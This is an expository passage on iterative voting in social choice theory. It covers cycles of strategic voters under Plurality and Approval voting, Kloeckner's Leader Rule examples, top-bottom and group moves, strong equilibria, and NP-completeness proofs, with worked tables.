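In one cycle with six voters, the poll itself changes. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates a, c, b, and voters 3 and 4 rank them b, c, a. Voter 5 ranks them c, a, b, and voter 6 ranks them c, b, a. On a scale from 0 for a voter's last choice to 1 for their favourite, voters 1 to 4 value c at more than 9/11, and voters 5 and 6 value their second choice at more than 1/2.

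| Ballots of voters 1 to 6 | Scores of a, b, c | Next changes |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, b, b, c, c | 2, 2, 2 | voters 1 to 4 move to c, voter 5 to a, voter 6 to b |
| c, c, c, c, a, b | 1, 1, 4 | voters 5 and 6 return to c |
| c, c, c, c, c, c | 0, 0, 6 | voters 1 and 2 return to a, voters 3 and 4 to b |

With three candidates, at least four voters must change their ballots in any cycle of three rounds. The argument begins with the fact that a voter never votes for her least favourite, so a voter who changes her ballot alternates between two ballots. Over three rounds, she must keep her ballot exactly once. If she is the only one to move in some round, she sees the same scores from the other voters afterwards and keeps her new ballot in the next round.

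Suppose only two voters were active. In the round when voter 1 keeps her ballot, voter 2 moves alone, so voter 2 keeps his ballot in the next round. Voter 1 then moves alone and has to keep her ballot in the round after that. She would keep it twice in three rounds, which is impossible. Weigel and colleagues exclude three active voters with a longer case analysis. A computer search found no example with four or five, but they have not proved that six is the minimum.

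The winner can also change. In another election with six voters, the poll goes from 2, 2, 2 to 1, 4, 1, with b alone in the lead. It is then 3, 2, 1 for two rounds, with a alone in the lead, before the tie returns.

Cycles can also be much longer. For every odd ℓ ≥ 3, Weigel and colleagues construct an election with three candidates and 3(ℓ + 4) voters in which the poll repeats every ℓ rounds. There are ℓ + 4 pairs of voters, and in each pair one voter ranks the candidates a, c, b and the other ranks them b, c, a. The remaining ℓ + 4 voters always vote for c. A pair is split if each member votes for their favourite and pooled if both vote for c.

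For ℓ = 5, there are 27 voters, and the truthful state leads to the following polls.

| Round | Split pairs | Scores of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9, 9, 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 27 |
| 2 | 8 | 8, 8, 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 2, 23 |
| 4 | 5 | 5, 5, 17 |
| 5 | 4 | 4, 4, 19 |
| 6 | 3 | 3, 3, 21 |
| 7 | 6 | 6, 6, 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 2, 2, 23 |

When the number of split pairs is odd, every split pair pools and every pooled pair splits. Two voters who both rank the candidates a, c, b can respond to the same poll in opposite ways. The one who votes for c leaves out her own vote, so she sees a smaller lead for c than the one who votes for a does. With the fewest trembles that make her vote matter, it can only help a catch up with c, so she returns to a. The one who votes for a needs more ballots to tremble before her vote can help a, and that many trembles could also bring b level with c. She would rather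 protect c, so she switches to c.

When the number is even, the answer also depends on how much a voter values c. Weigel and colleagues choose these utilities so that the number of split pairs takes ℓ different values before it repeats. Round 8 has the same poll as round 3 but a different split pair, so the full list of ballots repeats only every 2ℓ rounds. Candidate c leads throughout the cycle. It is unknown whether such long cycles can also change the winner.

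Weigel and colleagues leave open whether these voters can cycle when they move one at a time. An earlier example from Obraztsova and colleagues shows that they can with six candidates. Six of the nine voters in the example rank a first. Voter 7 ranks the candidates b, c, d, a, e, f, voter 8 ranks them f, e, a, d, c, b, and voter 9 ranks c first. Each voter values her favourite at 100 and the others between 1 and 5. This election has no trembling-hand equilibrium, so in every state some voter wants to change her ballot.

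From the truthful state, for instance, voter 7 can move from b to c, because c already has voter 9's vote and so needs fewer trembles than b to catch a. Voter 8 then moves from f to a to make it harder for c to catch a. Now that a has seven votes, b needs no more trembles than c, so voter 7 returns to b. This weakens c, so voter 8 returns to f, which restores the truthful state.

### When some voters miss a poll

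Kloeckner proved that many cycles in which every voter responds to every poll persist even if some voters don't respond. In his model, each group of voters follows a fixed rule that depends only on the published result. If no step of a cycle depends on a tie, voters can deviate from their rules within some margin without changing the sequence of winners.

The reason is that small disturbances do not add up. At each step of such a cycle, a slight change in the poll changes neither its winner nor the ballots the voters cast in response, so any deviation in the next poll comes only from the latest round.

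In Kloeckner's main examples, voters use Approval voting and follow the Leader Rule of the economist Jean-François Laslier. A voter approves everyone she prefers to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner too if she prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up. Laslier showed that if there is a Condorcet winner, an equilibrium exists and that candidate wins in every equilibrium. But voters may not reach an equilibrium, as the following election shows.

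| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | a, b, c, d |
| 1,000 | b, a, c, d |
| 1,001 | c, a, d, b |
| 1,002 | d, a, b, c |
| 1,004 | b, c, a, d |
| 1,008 | c, d, a, b |
| 1,016 | d, b, a, c |

Candidate a is the Condorcet winner. Suppose a poll puts b first and a second. In the next poll, 4,027 voters approve d, 3,111 approve a, 3,020 approve b and 2,009 approve c. Then c leads the following poll with 4,113 approvals, b leads the one after that with 4,122, and the cycle repeats. More than half of the 6,131 voters approve a in each of these polls, but a always comes second. Of the 12 possible combinations of winner and runner-up, more than two thirds lead to this cycle.

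A smaller example has an even worse result. Of 12 voters, three rank the candidates a, b, c, and three rank them b, a, c. One likes only a, and five like only c. If the first six approve both a and b, a wins with seven approvals to b's six and c's five. Since c no longer seems a threat, those six voters each approve only their favourite in the next round, and c wins with five approvals to a's four and b's three. They then approve both again. Seven of the 12 voters rank c last, yet c wins if the election is held after an odd number of these changes. In a large electorate with the same proportions, the cycle continues even if 15% of voters keep their old ballots after each poll.

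To see how common such failures are, Kloeckner generated 100,000 elections with six candidates for each of several distributions of preferences. He counted elections that had a Condorcet winner but also a cycle or equilibrium in which another candidate won. Under the Leader Rule, these made up 1.3% of the elections with a Condorcet winner when preferences were uniformly random, and at most 0.3% when voters and candidates had positions on one or more political axes. There were none with a single axis, where Kloeckner proved that the process always converges.

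The results were much worse when voters refused to approve candidates below a personal limit, as the five supporters of c do. The proportion rose to 6.3% with uniformly random preferences and to 15% with a single axis.

### Favourite first, winner last

Goldberg and colleagues studied a simpler kind of move for rules with ranked ballots, called a top-bottom move. A voter whose favourite isn't winning puts her favourite first and the current winner last, without checking whether this improves the result.

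Suppose two voters rank three candidates, and the voting rule is Pareto efficient, meaning that it never elects a candidate whom every ballot ranks below the same rival. If the voters make top-bottom moves one at a time, they cannot cycle through more than two states. Each voter always puts her favourite first, so she has only two possible ballots, and a longer cycle would have to go through all four combinations of ballots. At one of these combinations, the rule would have to violate Pareto efficiency.

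If both voters may move at once, a cycle can be as long as the number of candidates. Let voter 1 rank the candidates a, b, c and voter 2 rank them b, a, c. Suppose the rule must also elect any candidate who is the only one ranked in the top two on every ballot.

| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bac | a | voter 2 puts a last |
| abc, bca | b | voter 1 puts b last |
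| acb, bca | c | both put c last |

If the rule elects b in the first row, the voters swap roles. Goldberg and colleagues extend this cycle to any number of candidates. The cycle does not occur under Plurality. Because Plurality counts only first places, top-bottom moves from the truthful state never change the winner.

### Groups that agree on a new winner

Voters who coordinate can make a candidate win if enough of them prefer that candidate to the current winner. A strong equilibrium is a state in which no group of voters can change the winner to one they all prefer. Under Plurality, at least half the voters must prefer the winner in such a state to any given rival.

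Goldberg and colleagues consider group moves in which everyone who changes her ballot votes for the new winner. They give an election with five voters and a strong equilibrium that the voters can never reach if they start truthfully. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates a, b, c. Voter 3 ranks them b, a, c, voter 4 ranks them c, a, b, and voter 5 ranks them c, b, a. In a tie, c beats both others and b beats a.

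The table shows every state that they can reach from the truthful one.

| State | Ballots of voters 1 to 5 | Winner | Possible group moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (truthful) | a, a, b, c, c | c | voter 3 to a (state 2); voters 1 and 2 to b (state 3) |
| 2 | a, a, a, c, c | a | voters 3 and 5 to b (state 4) |
| 3 | b, b, b, c, c | b | voters 1, 2 and 4 to a (state 5) |
| 4 | a, a, b, c, b | b | voter 4 to a (state 6); voter 5 to c (state 1) |
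| 5 | a, a, b, a, c | a | voter 4 to c (state 1) |
| 6 | a, a, b, a, b | a | voters 4 and 5 to c (state 1) |

A majority prefers a to each of the other candidates, but the result is a strong equilibrium only if voters 1 to 4 all vote for a. Voter 3 votes for a only to stop c, and voter 4 votes for a only to stop b. Whenever one of them votes for a, the other can still join voter 5 and make a lose. No order of moves leads to both voting for a at the same time.

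If only one voter may move at a time, the process stops after one step in state 2, which is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong Nash equilibrium.

### How hard is it to predict what groups will do?

Checking whether a state is a strong equilibrium is easy. For each rival of the current winner, we let everyone who prefers the rival vote for it. If the rival still loses, no smaller group could make it win. Finding a path to a strong equilibrium is much harder. Goldberg and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether voters who start truthfully can reach one within a given number of group moves.

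The proof translates a known hard problem into an election. The problem is to decide, given n elements and n sets of three elements each, with every element in exactly three sets, whether some n/3 of the sets together contain every element. The election has a candidate for each set, a voter for each element, and a candidate w who wins in every strong equilibrium. Every element voter must eventually vote for w. But element voters prefer most other candidates to w, so each moves to w only when the candidate for one of her own three sets is winning.

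Each time a set's candidate wins, at most three more element voters can move to w. The group therefore needs at least two moves for every three elements, one to elect a set's candidate and one to make w the winner again. It can finish in 2n/3 moves only if n/3 sets cover all the elements.

By the second theorem, finding a cycle of a given length through a given state is also NP-complete when voters have different weights. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two parts with the same sum. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the election has three voters with these weights, who rank the candidates b, c, a, and a fourth voter with weight 1, who ranks them c, a, b. Candidate a also has three fixed votes, and b has one. Ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate, and all four voters start by voting for c.

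| Scores of a, b, c | Winner | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 7 | c | the voter with weight 3 moves to b |
| 3, 4, 4 | b | the fourth voter moves to a |
| 4, 4, 3 | a | both return to c |

The voters with weights 1 and 2 could start the cycle instead, since their weights also total 3. If a group with more than half of the total weight moved to b, the fourth voter could not stop b from winning, and the process would end. A group with less than half could not make b win. A cycle through the first state therefore exists only if the numbers split evenly. Without an even split, there is no cycle of any length from that state, so deciding whether any such cycle exists is just as hard.

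### What this means for voters who move alone

Neither theorem shows that the same questions are hard for single-voter moves. When voters of equal weight make direct replies one at a time under Plurality, there are no cycles and every run ends in a Nash equilibrium. Voters with different weights can cycle even when they move alone, but the proof for groups doesn't establish how hard these cycles are to detect. In the example, the last step needs two voters to return to c together. If the voter with weight 3 returns alone, c wins by six votes to four, and no single voter can improve on that.

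The second theorem also depends on large weights. Fast methods exist for dividing a list of small numbers evenly, so this proof gives no reason to think that cycles are hard to detect when all votes count equally.

When voters move one at a time, the process always stops, but the order of moves determines where, which makes some questions hard for a different reason. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether best replies can lead from the truthful state to a given equilibrium. *Analysis of Equilibria in Iterative Voting Schemes* (Rabinovich, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2015) also showed that this problem becomes easy if voters are truth-biased. Every equilibrium they can then reach has at most one untruthful ballot, and a computer can list all of these equilibria in time proportional to mn.

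Predicting the winner can also be easier than predicting the ballots. Goldberg and colleagues cite two results from Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues, in *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*. Deciding whether a candidate wins after at least one sequence of single moves is NP-hard, but a fast method can decide whether the candidate wins after all of them.
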